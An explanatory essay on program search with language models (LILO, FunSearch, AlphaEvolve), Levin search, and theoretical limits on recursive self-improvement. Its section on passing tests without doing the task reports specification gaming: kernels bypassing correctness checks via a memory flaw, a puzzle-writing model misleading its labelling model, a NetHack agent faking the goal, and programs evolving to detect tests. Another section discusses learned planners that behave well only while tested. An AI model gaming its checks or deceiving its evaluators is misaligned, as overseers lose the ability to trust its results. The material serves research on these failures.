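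One function LILO learned matches any vowel. It combines five letters, which can be chosen in order in 26^5, or about 12 million, ways. The language model has already learned which letters are vowels, so it can write them into its solutions without searching through these combinations. Stitch then turns the five letters into a function, which later programs can use to define consonants.

Stitch gives its functions names such as "fn_42". When Grand and colleagues showed the language model functions with these names, it solved fewer tasks than it did without them. A language model uses names to infer what code does, whereas a conventional search treats a name only as a token with a probability. LILO therefore prompts the model to write a readable name and a short description for each function, based on examples of its use. How hard a library entry is to use then depends on its length and on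 how well the model can interpret it.

LILO also rebuilds its library from the original language in every round, which is practical because Stitch takes only seconds. It can drop a function that looked useful early but no longer shortens the code, while the store in OOPS only grows. Grand and colleagues tested LILO on string editing, questions about scenes, and drawing. In all three, it solved more tasks than a version of DreamCoder that also used the descriptions.

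### Do the systems reuse what they store?

Other systems leave the whole library to a language model, without a compression step. The papers on two of them, LEGO-Prover and TroVE, reported better results in mathematics. LEGO-Prover writes proofs in Isabelle, a language for computer-checked proofs, and stores the lemmas it has proved. TroVE answers mathematical questions by writing Python programs and stores helper functions. In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) counted how often the two systems reused their stored code.

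LEGO-Prover had learned more than 20,000 lemmas. Only 1,233 appeared in the model's input on a successful final attempt, and only one of these appeared word for word in two solutions. Including lemmas that had the same name but slightly different text, six appeared in two solutions and none appeared in more than two.

TroVE's libraries contained 15 functions after 3,201 test questions. TroVE reused two of them in correct answers, a check for perfect squares once and a check for prime numbers twice.

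The researchers then switched off reuse to see whether the results got worse. For LEGO-Prover, they gave each problem its own library, so no lemma could pass from one problem to another. On 12 problems with 50 attempts each, this version solved only one fewer problem than the original. They suggest that LEGO-Prover mainly benefits from breaking a problem into lemmas and trying again when a proof fails, neither of which requires a shared library.

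TroVE writes 15 programs for each question, five of which must use the library, and picks an answer largely by majority vote. When researchers replaced those five with programs that didn't use the library, accuracy rose in three of the four subjects tested, including from 25.8% to 29.0% in number theory. TroVE's gains apparently came from the extra attempts and the vote, and using the library mostly lowered accuracy.

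Berlot-Attwell and colleagues point out several limits of these findings. Twelve problems give a library little chance to be useful, and stored lemmas might help as examples even if no proof copies them. The problems may also have too little in common. The researchers suspect this of TroVE's questions, because Python's standard libraries already contain most of the functions that the solutions share. Both experiments used models that are now old and weak.

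The results therefore show that a rise in accuracy is poor evidence that a library works, since a strong model can solve a problem without a good library and a weak one may fail even with it. Establishing that a library helps requires a count of reuse and a comparison in which only reuse is switched off. The results don't show that library learning fails in general. Removing the library made EC2 and DreamCoder perform much worse, though their tasks came from narrow domains with much shared structure.

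More recent work has returned to compression. *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* (2025) presents Librarian, a method in which language models rewrite several programs around a shared library, and MiniCode, a benchmark that scores the rewrite by how much shorter the code becomes. Librarian works on small programs, but coding agents did poorly at this kind of rewriting. According to the paper, compression may not correlate with reuse, and how to measure reuse across large collections of software remains an open question.

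*Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (2026) uses a language model without a compression objective as one of several models of how people learn. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 has to reproduce a series of patterns by writing Python, and can keep helper functions from one pattern to the next. The researchers chose the weakest setting that could still complete the patterns within five rounds of corrections. DreamCoder needed its library to make the search feasible when it learned to sort, but a model that can already complete every task doesn't. A library can still make that model's programs shorter, but the number of solved tasks wouldn't measure this.

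## Language models as the prior, and the dependence on a checker

A search with a simple prior has almost no chance of finding a particular 200-token program. In a language of 20 equally likely tokens, the program's probability is about 10^-260. A language model trained on code can usually predict much of what comes next. If it gives each of the 200 tokens a probability of 95%, sampling from the model takes about 29,000 attempts on average to produce the whole program. At 90% per token, it takes about 1.4 billion.

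Several systems use a language model in this way. The model writes candidate programs, and the user supplies an evaluator, an ordinary program that runs and scores them.

### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced Google DeepMind's FunSearch. One of FunSearch's tasks was to choose as many points as possible from an eight-dimensional grid, with three positions along each dimension, so that no three chosen points lie in a line. The grid has 6,561 points, so there are too many combinations to try them all.

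In FunSearch, the language model writes only a function that assigns each point a priority. A fixed routine builds the set of points by repeatedly adding the highest-priority point that doesn't complete a line, and the function's score is the size of the set. Each prompt contains two earlier functions, the lower-scoring one first, and the model writes a third. To keep a mediocre idea from dominating, FunSearch maintains several separate populations of programs. It periodically clears the worst half and restarts them with good programs from the others.

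FunSearch used on the order of a million samples to find a set of 512 points, larger than any known before. With a million candidates of equal length, Levin search would cover only the programs that are 20 bits long, which is less than three typed characters.

FunSearch changes a single function of up to about 20 lines. Its successor AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe, can change hundreds of lines across a whole file. The user supplies a first version, marks the parts that may change, and writes the evaluator. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

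1. Select an earlier program, and put it into a prompt with other programs and their scores.
2. Ask one of Google's Gemini models for changes to the code.
3. Run the changed program and score it.
4. Store the program and its scores for use in later prompts.

Storing intermediate versions lets the search proceed in small steps. AlphaEvolve's program for finding matrix multiplication methods took 15 successive changes. If each had a probability of one in 1,000, finding all 15 at once would take about 10^45 samples. Finding them one at a time would take about 15,000, provided each raised the score. The scores thus partly replace Solomonoff's training sequences. When Novikov and colleagues gave the model the same starting program every time, the results were much worse.

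For many mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve looks for a program that searches for solutions, instead of looking for a solution directly. Each candidate program gets a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best solution found so far. One slow query to the language model can therefore start a fast search through millions of possibilities.

### Compared with Levin search

| | Levin search | AlphaEvolve |
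|---|---|---|
| Prior | 2^-l(p), which never changes | The model's probabilities, which depend on the prompt |
| Time | In proportion to the prior, with a limit that keeps doubling | Limits set by the user, often with longer tests for promising programs |
| Checker | Accepts or rejects an answer | Gives a program one or more scores |
| Reuse | None | Good programs go into later prompts for the same problem |
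| Result | The first answer that passes | The best program found within the budget |

Levin's bound, t(p)/P(p), requires a fixed prior and a growing time limit, and AlphaEvolve has neither. Its prompts change as scores improve, which changes the prior. Suppose a useful program has a probability of one in 10,000 under a fixed prompt, and each test takes up to 100 seconds. Finding the program then takes at most a million seconds of testing on average, or just under two hours on 150 processors, the number FunSearch typically used. If new prompts lower the probability to one in 10 million, the search takes up to 77 days on average.

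Adaptive Levin Search has the same weakness, and the same remedy would work. Reserving half of the samples for the original prompt would at most double the search time. The fixed time limit is a separate problem, because a program that needs 101 seconds will never pass a test with a 100-second limit.

AlphaEvolve also gives no guarantee for new instances. Levin search checks its answer to every instance, but people may use a program from AlphaEvolve on inputs that the evaluator never tried. The result is still certain when the evaluator's test is exact and complete. For example, anyone can check that no three of FunSearch's 512 points lie in a line, regardless of how the program found them.

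### Matrix multiplication and Google's own software

Applying Strassen's method twice multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method with 48, the first improvement in 56 years that works for complex numbers and that programs can apply repeatedly to larger matrices. The saving grows with matrix size, reaching about 12% for 4,096 × 4,096 matrices. The number of multiplications grows as the matrix width to the power 2.79, down only slightly from 2.81 and far above the 2.376 that theorists had reached by 1990. AlphaEvolve's method uses complex numbers even for real matrices, but the University of Lille's catalogue of such methods includes a later variant that avoids this.

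AlphaEvolve improved the best known method for multiplying matrices of 14 different sizes. On more than 50 other mathematical problems, it matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. In 11 dimensions, for example, it arranged 593 equal spheres so that they all touch a central one, beating the previous record of 592.

The gains in Google's own software were more directly useful:

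- A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity on average.
- A better way of dividing large matrices made a routine used in training Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.
- Changes to the code that computes attention, a central operation in language models, made it 32% faster in one widely used configuration.

The second result means that Gemini helped speed up its own training. Total training time fell by only 1%, presumably because the routine accounts for only about 5% of it. Novikov and colleagues called the gains moderate and noted that each round of such feedback takes months. At 1% per round, halving the training time would take 69 rounds. Automation also saved engineers' time by cutting the tuning of the routine to days, from months according to Novikov and colleagues or from weeks according to Google DeepMind's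 *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

### Later systems

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the company now regularly uses the system to design its AI chips. AlphaEvolve also took two days to find better rules for deciding which data to keep in fast memory, work that had previously taken people months. The payment company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models.

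Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and measured how much the choice of language model matters. On one problem, a cheap model needed about twice as many queries as a model that cost 15 to 30 times as much per token. The cheap model therefore cost less overall, and it beat the published record for a few dollars. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate solutions. A better prior reduces the number of samples needed, but the total cost also depends on the price of each sample.

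Small hints from experts could matter more. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve had to make a certain type of point set as small as possible. Its sets were much larger than the smallest known until the researchers told it what size was possible. It then found much smaller sets almost immediately and eventually matched the known size, although the researchers hadn't told it how to do so.

Other groups have changed the loop itself. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. In *AgenticEvolve*, Peng, Lan and colleagues (2026) let the language model run its own experiments on a program between evaluations. With three models, this produced better programs on two design tasks than the same system did without experiments. It reached the other systems' final quality with far fewer evaluations, at a similar cost.

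AlphaEvolve's language model doesn't learn from the search, so it starts the next problem with the same prior. TTT-Discover instead trains the model on the problem during the search, as *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) explains. This resembles the training loop for Levin tree search, except that TTT-Discover adapts the model to a single problem.

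### Passing the test without doing the task

A program search returns whatever passes the test, which may not be what the tester wanted. Suppose a real solution has a prior probability of 2^-60, and a trick that passes the checker without solving the problem has one of 2^-40. If both take equally long to run, Levin search finds the trick about a million times sooner. In an evolutionary search, a trick can take over even if it appears late, because it may score higher than any real solution could, and the search builds its next prompts from high-scoring programs.

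In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced its AI CUDA Engineer, which combines language models with evolutionary search to write kernels, small programs for graphics processors. The company reported kernels 10 to 100 times faster than standard ones (Import AI, 2025). Outsiders who tested the kernels could not confirm the speedups. Sakana then admitted that some kernels had bypassed the correctness check through a memory flaw in the test program (quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025).

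One such exploit is possible when a test calculates the right answer first and leaves it in memory. A kernel that requests a block of the same size and returns it unchanged may then return the right answer very quickly, because it has calculated nothing. Sakana's revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, introduces a new benchmark that tests kernels under more varied conditions.

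Georgiev and colleagues saw similar behaviour in mathematics. If a function must never be negative but the evaluator tests it only at certain points, AlphaEvolve may find a function that is negative between those points.

Using a language model as the checker creates other loopholes. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called ACES in which one model wrote programming puzzles and another labelled the skills each puzzle required. The first model began adding comments that claimed its simple puzzles needed advanced skills, and the second copied these claims into its labels. The researchers fixed this by hiding the comments from the second model.

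A checker that has worked so far may also fail when the search improves. In the game NetHack, one task is to reach a character called the Oracle, deep in a dungeon. A new system, with rewards based on a language model's judgement of progress, passed the test for this task in 40% of attempts by using a trick that earlier systems had not found. It stayed on the first level and ate a mold that causes hallucinations, which make monsters look like other characters. The test counted the task as solved once a nearby monster looked like the Oracle.

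Google reduced the risk by limiting what AlphaEvolve could change. The rule for assigning jobs only ranks machines that other software has already found suitable, and the matrix routine's rule only decides how to divide the work. A bad rule would make either system slower but could not make its results wrong. The attention code had no such protection, so human experts confirmed it was correct for all inputs.

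Designing a good evaluator can take longer than the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions, though Georgiev and colleagues usually needed at most a few hours to set up a problem.

### Could the search select a program with its own aims?

A program may pass a test by behaving differently while it is being tested. Dharna and colleagues recount a 2001 experiment by Wilke and colleagues with self-copying programs. The researchers tested each mutant separately and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates rose anyway, because the programs had evolved to recognise the test's inputs and stop copying during the test.

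Those programs were far too simple to have aims. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, considered much more complex ones in the 2016 essay "What does the universal prior actually look like?". A prior over all programs includes some that simulate entire worlds, and intelligent beings might evolve in a few of those worlds. If those beings realised that someone was using the prior to make predictions, they could predict accurately to gain influence, then falsely when that served their aims.

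*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) makes a related argument about machine learning. When a task is varied enough, a program that plans towards a goal can be much shorter than one that stores a response to every situation, so the search may select a planner. Tests show only how the planner behaves, and many different goals can produce the same test behaviour. Whatever its goal, a planner that understands it is being tested has a reason to pass, and it may act differently afterwards.

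Hubinger and colleagues suggested that penalising running time could make planners less likely. Levin search penalises it only weakly, because doubling the running time counts as much as adding one bit of length. A planner that is 1,000 bits shorter than a table of responses can take up to 2^1,000 times as long and still be found first.

One doubt is that a program with a hidden aim must reason about its testers as well as solve the task, so removing that reasoning should leave a shorter and faster program. Christiano raised this possibility in 2018 by asking whether the smallest circuit for a task could contain such an aim. The argument isn't conclusive, because a planner's aim may not be a separate, removable part.

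Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected in 2024 to arguments that count possible goals. Far more neural networks memorise their training examples than learn a general rule, so the same counting would predict that training never produces networks that generalise, yet it often does. The outcome of a search depends on how much probability it gives to each kind of program, and counting the programs of each kind isn't enough to determine that probability.

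The argument also needs programs large enough to contain a planner. Even a supercomputer would take decades to find an 80-bit program by Levin search, and 80 bits can't hold a planner that understands its testers. AlphaEvolve's programs are longer, but people can read them. The concern applies more to the language model, which comes from a much larger search over billions of parameters. If a model had aims of its own, they could influence the programs it proposes, and the evaluator would detect this only if it lowered the programs' scores.

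### Tasks with and without a good measure

Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* tested how well AI agents do research when a computer can score the results. Nine agents looked for ways to train a model without fully reliable labels. After 800 hours of combined work, costing about $18,000, their best method recovered 97% of the performance that correct labels would have added.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) applied this approach to ten failures that public benchmarks can measure, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents proposed, tested and revised training methods for small models. They reduced all ten failures while largely preserving the models' general abilities.

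In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on deception, while human researchers closed 20%. The humans contributed ideas, whereas the agents could keep testing and improving theirs, so the figures don't compare the quality of ideas alone. The best methods also worked on benchmarks withheld from the agents and on models up to 4.7 times larger, so they are less likely to have merely exploited the original tests.

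Agents did much worse at judging research that nobody had carried out yet. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton showed models pairs of AI safety proposals and asked which one experienced researchers preferred. The best model was right on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human experts. Random guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time.

TASTE measures agreement with experts, not whether a proposal would have led to good research. It uses pairs on which the experts agreed because, according to Anthropic, the tasks that are hardest to verify have no other standard. A commenter on the *TASTE* post objected that the experts spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and the models used little computation, so neither may have shown their best judgement.

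Even when a task can be measured, someone has to notice when the measure fails. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes a case where a researcher missed that an agent was gaming its metric. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that automated research could convince people that a dangerous AI is safe, even if no agent is trying to deceive them. Reviewers will miss a mistake they can't recognise, whether or not it was deliberate.

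## What the optimality theorems say about self-improvement

In recursive self-improvement, a system's improvements make it better at finding further improvements. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies the term even when people still do almost all the work. Yampolskiy's *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) reserves it for systems that themselves become better at making improvements. Under this narrower definition, inventing a faster kind of memory counts but buying more memory doesn't.

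Yampolskiy describes two ways for a system to find such improvements. It could understand enough computer science to design its own replacement, or search all programs up to some length for one provably better than itself. He counts OOPS and the Gödel machine as variants of this exhaustive search, which he considers optimal in theory but infeasible in practice.

The theorems on universal search don't imply that a program must improve itself without limit, or that it cannot improve at all. The first conclusion might seem to follow because the program already runs every better program, and the second because it is already optimal.

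### A search that already runs its successors

Suppose someone invents a better search method S′ and writes it as a program of l(S′) bits. Levin search already runs S′ for a fraction 2^-l(S′) of the time. If S′ solves a problem in t steps, including checking the solution, Levin search solves it within about 2^l(S′) × t steps. Replacing Levin search with S′ therefore speeds up the search by at most a factor of 2^l(S′), however large the problem is. Hutter used the same reasoning to show that SIMPLE is at most a constant factor slower than SEARCH.

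This also limits how much a short improvement can achieve. A 20-bit searcher can be at most about a million times faster than Levin search on any problem, and a searcher that is 10^30 times faster must be at least about 100 bits long. The limit hardly matters for software of ordinary size, because a program of 1,000 characters has 8,000 bits and so could be up to 10^2,408 times faster.

Self-improvement cannot lower the growth rate of an asymptotically optimal solver's runtime. Schmidhuber wrote that, from an asymptotic point of view, learning from earlier searches "does not buy anything", but he built OOPS because the constants matter in practice. For example, Levin search can take 36 years to find a 50-bit program that runs for only a microsecond.

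Levin search also loses time because it doesn't keep the improvements it finds. Suppose a program spends 10^12 steps improving itself and then needs 1,000 steps per problem. On a million problems, it takes about 10^12 steps. If it had to start from its original version each time, it would take about 10^18. Levin search restarts the program for every problem, and also gives it only a small share of the time. Levin search can avoid repeating the improvement only if the improved version is short enough to find directly.

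In *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, Yampolskiy sketches an attempted proof that deliberate self-improvement is impossible, which also relies on self-inclusion. Suppose a program can't solve some problem. If it could rewrite itself into a program that can, the rewriting would be part of its method for solving the problem, so it could solve the problem. This is a contradiction, so no such rewrite exists.

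The proof works only if "can solve" ignores time and the program receives no information from outside. In that sense, Levin search can already solve every solvable problem that has a checker, so no rewrite could enable it to solve more of them. But a rewrite could still cut the time needed to solve a problem from 36 years to a microsecond.

A result by Mahoney that Yampolskiy cites has a similar limitation. If a program keeps rewriting itself without outside input, the shortest description of its n-th version grows at most in proportion to log n, because the original program and n are enough to reproduce that version. Even for the millionth version, writing down n takes only 20 bits. Yampolskiy concludes that such a program could gain very little knowledge.

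However, description length ignores computation time. A short program can print the first billion prime numbers, so a table of them contains almost no information in this sense, but having the table still saves a lot of time.

### Where a better prior comes from

A system that keeps using Levin search can improve it by changing the prior. Going from a prior P to a new prior P′ makes the search for program p faster by a factor of P′(p)/P(p), but the new probabilities still can't add up to more than 1. Suppose the old prior was accurate, so that future tasks need each program p with probability P(p). The average speedup factor is then

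Σ P(p) × P′(p)/P(p) = Σ P′(p) ≤ 1.

No change of prior can therefore achieve an average factor above 1. If both priors add up to exactly 1, the average number of bits saved is

Σ P(p) × log₂(P′(p)/P(p)) = −D(P‖P′).

D(P‖P′) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is zero if the two are equal and positive otherwise, so any change to an accurate prior loses bits on average. Here is an example with four equally likely programs.

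| Program | Old prior | New prior | Speedup factor | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/2 | −1 |
| D | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/2 | −1 |
| Average | | | 1 | −1/4 |

The average search takes longer with the new prior, even though the average factor is 1. If each program runs for one second, every search takes 4 seconds with the old prior. With the new one, the searches take 2, 4, 8 and 8 seconds, an average of 5.5 seconds.

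The rule limits the average speedup factor, not the average time, so a searcher can sometimes save time without learning anything new. Suppose program A is the right one 90% of the time and program B 10% of the time, and each runs for one second. If the searcher divides its time 90 to 10, finding A takes 1.1 seconds and finding B takes 10, for an average of 2 seconds. If it divides its time 75 to 25, the average falls to 1.6 seconds, because finding B now takes only 4 seconds. That is the best division for these probabilities, so changing it again can't lower the average further.

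Larger gains are possible if the old prior was wrong. If tasks follow another distribution Q, the average saving is D(Q‖P) − D(Q‖P′) bits, which is largest when P′ equals Q. Suppose P gives equal probability to a billion programs, but the tasks need only a thousand of them, all equally often. A searcher that knows which thousand saves about 20 bits per task, which makes it a million times faster. To save more, it would need clues about which of the thousand each task requires.

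The information about Q has to come from experience, data or a designer. Language models get much of it from human-written text and code. Schmidhuber states that any speedup in OOPS comes from information in the order of the tasks, which is why the method has "ordered" in its name. The 2,000-fold boost to the Towers of Hanoi solver, a gain of 11 bits, came from exercises he had chosen with the recursive solution in mind.

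The "no free lunch" theorems state that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. Yampolskiy concludes from them that a universal search through possible minds is infeasible, because no information is available to narrow it down. Schmidhuber had already objected to such arguments in the OOPS paper, because the theorems assume that problems are drawn independently from a finite set, with equal probability. No such uniform distribution exists over infinitely many problems, and real problems tend to resemble each other. OOPS helps only if problems are related in this way, but Schmidhuber expected it to do little harm if they aren't.

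The conservation argument has the same limit. It rules out gains only for a system whose prior already matches its tasks, and there is no reason to expect the prior 2^-l(p) on an arbitrary machine to match them.

### How much room there is

For a problem with a checker, the total gain can't exceed Levin search's time divided by the best solver's time. In the 50-bit example, that ratio is about 10^15, or 50 doublings. A system that doubled its speed every month would reach this limit in just over four years.

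Yampolskiy gives the example of an optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to make them faster. In his hypothetical figures, applying the compiler to its own code might make it 20% more efficient, then another 3%, and after a few more rounds it would stop improving. It would stop because its method could find no more improvements, though it may still be far short of the best possible compiler. Yampolskiy also mentions checkers, where computers have worked out perfect play, so more intelligence cannot improve the result.

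Functions with Blum's speedup have no fastest program, so a faster one always exists. But no procedure finds all the faster programs, so a self-improving system could stop improving while better programs remain.

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) considers whether intelligence has an upper limit. He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments and measures it on a scale from 0 to 1. The top score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that makes optimal decisions but would need infinite computing power. Hutter writes that, at face value, an upper limit would make an intelligence explosion impossible.

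Hutter gives several reasons why this doesn't settle the matter. One is that the choice of scale affects what counts as an explosion. Suppose a chess program's score at time t is t, and a score of 1 is perfect play. As t approaches 1, the score also approaches 1, but if we measure strength as 1/(1 − t) instead, the same progress goes to infinity. Hutter considers the original scale more plausible, but points out that even a small lead near the top might decide who wins. He also doubts that humans are already close to the top, though he can't rule it out.

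Hutter also distinguishes intelligence from speed. If two programs always give the same outputs, it isn't clear that the faster one is more intelligent, and the theorems on universal search concern only speed.

Hutter considers an intelligence explosion implausible on fixed hardware, even if the algorithms improve. He doesn't derive this from the theorems, and they don't imply it. In the 50-bit example, they allow a speedup by a factor of 10^15 on the same computer, but only on one problem, which would not be a general increase in intelligence.

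### Testing whether a change is an improvement

When Levin search is used to factor a number, it can check a candidate answer with one multiplication, but there is no agreed test, let alone a quick one, for whether one AI is better than another. Yampolskiy argues that every change involves a trade-off, and asks how to compare a system that is better at chess with one that is better at poker. A self-improving system would also have to test for abilities it doesn't have itself.

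Even an agreed test could be too slow. Yampolskiy suggests that brute force might find the smallest program that can start the process, if that program is very short. Suppose it is 20 bits long, but testing a candidate takes a day. Levin search counts the test towards each candidate's running time, so it could need 2^20 days, or about 2,900 years. If the test took 1,000 steps, the search would need about a second at a billion steps per second.

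Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem. It implies that no procedure can decide for every program whether the function that program computes has a given property, such as being very intelligent, unless all computable functions have the property or none do. But a searcher can skip programs for which its test gives no answer. Yampolskiy accepts that programs designed for a specific purpose can avoid the problem.

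A system that aims to collect as much reward as possible over its lifetime would need that whole lifetime to fully test one strategy. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, therefore replaces such tests with proofs. A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem solver and a program that searches for proofs. The machine's axioms describe its hardware, its own code, whatever is known about the environment, and a utility function that measures success.

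The machine searches for a proof that making a particular rewrite of its code now leads to higher expected utility than keeping the code and continuing to search. Once it finds one, it makes the rewrite, which may replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher.

The Gödel machine's initial proof searcher is a version of Levin search. It tests "proof techniques", which are programs that write proofs, whereas Hutter's algorithm M lists proofs in order of length. This helps when a short technique can write a long proof. If a 60-bit technique writes a 1,000-bit proof, the search has to cover about 10^18 possibilities instead of 10^301.

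Checking the proofs is easy because the instructions for writing them allow only axioms and valid inferences. If the first rewrite keeps the proof searcher, the searcher can switch to OOPS and reuse successful proof techniques when searching for the next proof.

Levin search and M can never change their own search procedures, so they keep the same huge constants. Schmidhuber designed the Gödel machine to avoid this limitation. It doesn't have to calculate exact utilities to justify changing itself. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worth the brief time the change takes.

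But the unimproved search still has to find the first proof. If the shortest suitable technique has 100 bits, the factor is about 10^30, and the machine may never reach its first rewrite. The designer can shorten this search by adding useful theorems to the axioms, but those theorems are again information from outside.

The machine also ignores every improvement that it can't prove useful with the time and memory it has. Schmidhuber replies that humans can't do much either if no proof exists, but people adopt many improvements after testing them, without proof. Yampolskiy lists Löb's theorem as a further obstacle. It implies that a consistent system of axioms can't prove that everything it proves is true, which makes it harder for a machine to prove that it can trust a successor that relies on the same axioms.

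The Gödel machine also leaves open what makes one AI better than another, so its designer has to define this beforehand in the utility function.

### What each improvement contributes to the next

Even with a perfect test, the outcome depends on how much each improvement helps to find the next. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, modelled this with two equations:

dc/dt = R × x and d ln x/dt = A × c.

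Here c is the size of the computer science community, including machines that do the work of scientists, and x is the computing power a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the spending on such machines, and A is set so that a community of constant size 1 would double x every four years. More machines make computing cheaper, so each dollar can then buy more of them.

In this model, c reaches infinity in about 11 years if the first year's spending would buy machines equal to a tenth of the human community, and in more than 21 years with a tenth of that spending. Solomonoff wrote that infinities like this usually mean the equations have stopped being valid, but he thought a growth factor of at least 100 in those 11 years was very likely.

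The forecast depends on computing costs continuing to fall exponentially, not on a theorem about search. Solomonoff called this assumption critical and based it on past performance. In the model, it means that each doubling of x takes the same amount of work as the last. If each took twice as much work as the one before, the second equation would become d ln x/dt = A × c/x, and the infinity would disappear. With R = 0.1, c and x would then eventually double about every five years.

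*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) treats these returns as the central open question. It compares them to k in a nuclear reactor, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. If k is 0.9, each improvement leads to further improvements worth 0.9 times as much, and the total is ten times the first gain. If k is 1 or more, the total keeps growing until something reduces k below 1.

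Yudkowsky describes, without endorsing, the argument that k is low because most search spaces are exponentially large, so an investment of w units of work returns only about log w. Reinvesting that return adds almost nothing. For w = 10^15, log₂ w is about 50, and adding 50 to w changes the logarithm by less than 10^-13. An argument for a high k is that human evolution did not need exponentially more time for each substantial gain in intelligence.

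Levin search with a fixed prior fits the pessimistic case, since a thousand times as much computing power lets it find programs only ten bits longer. Improving the prior can change this. Suppose each improvement is ten bits longer than the last, and so would take the same searcher 1,024 times as long to find. Finding the first takes one second. The table shows how long the next three take if every improvement speeds up the search by the same factor.

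| Speedup from each improvement | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 second | 9 minutes | 3 days | 4 years |
| 1,024 | 1 second | 1 second | 1 second | 1 second |
| 2,048 | 1 second | 0.5 seconds | 0.25 seconds | 0.13 seconds |

The theorems are compatible with all three rows because they limit how much an improvement of a given length can gain but don't determine how much it does gain. Even the pattern in the last row can't continue forever. If running and testing a candidate takes a microsecond, the search time reaches that minimum after about 20 more improvements.

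Levin's and Hutter's theorems prove neither that takeoff is possible nor that it is impossible, because the answer depends on constants they leave open. A proof that it is possible would have to show that improvements with large enough gains exist and that the system can find and recognise them, while a proof that it is impossible would have to show that the gains run out before they amount to much.

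### The falling price of a benchmark score

For a rough sense of scale, suppose the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. In Levin search, a 13-fold reduction in the computation needed to find a solution is equivalent to shortening the solution by log₂ 13, or 3.7 bits.

For comparison, Schmidhuber assumed in 2002 that computers become about 1,000 times cheaper per decade, which is one bit a year. Solomonoff assumed that their cost halves every four years, which is a quarter of a bit a year. At 3.7 bits a year, gaining 50 bits, the difference between the 36-year search and running its solution directly, would take 13.5 years.

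The comparison is loose because such a price reflects what it costs to get answers from a finished model, not how long it takes to find a better one. Cheaper hardware and more efficient software lower this cost even if nobody's prior improves. People also do much of the work and supply new data, so a falling price doesn't show how fast an AI could improve on its own.

Many benchmarks also come with an answer key, so their prices tell us little about progress on tasks that have no reliable check.
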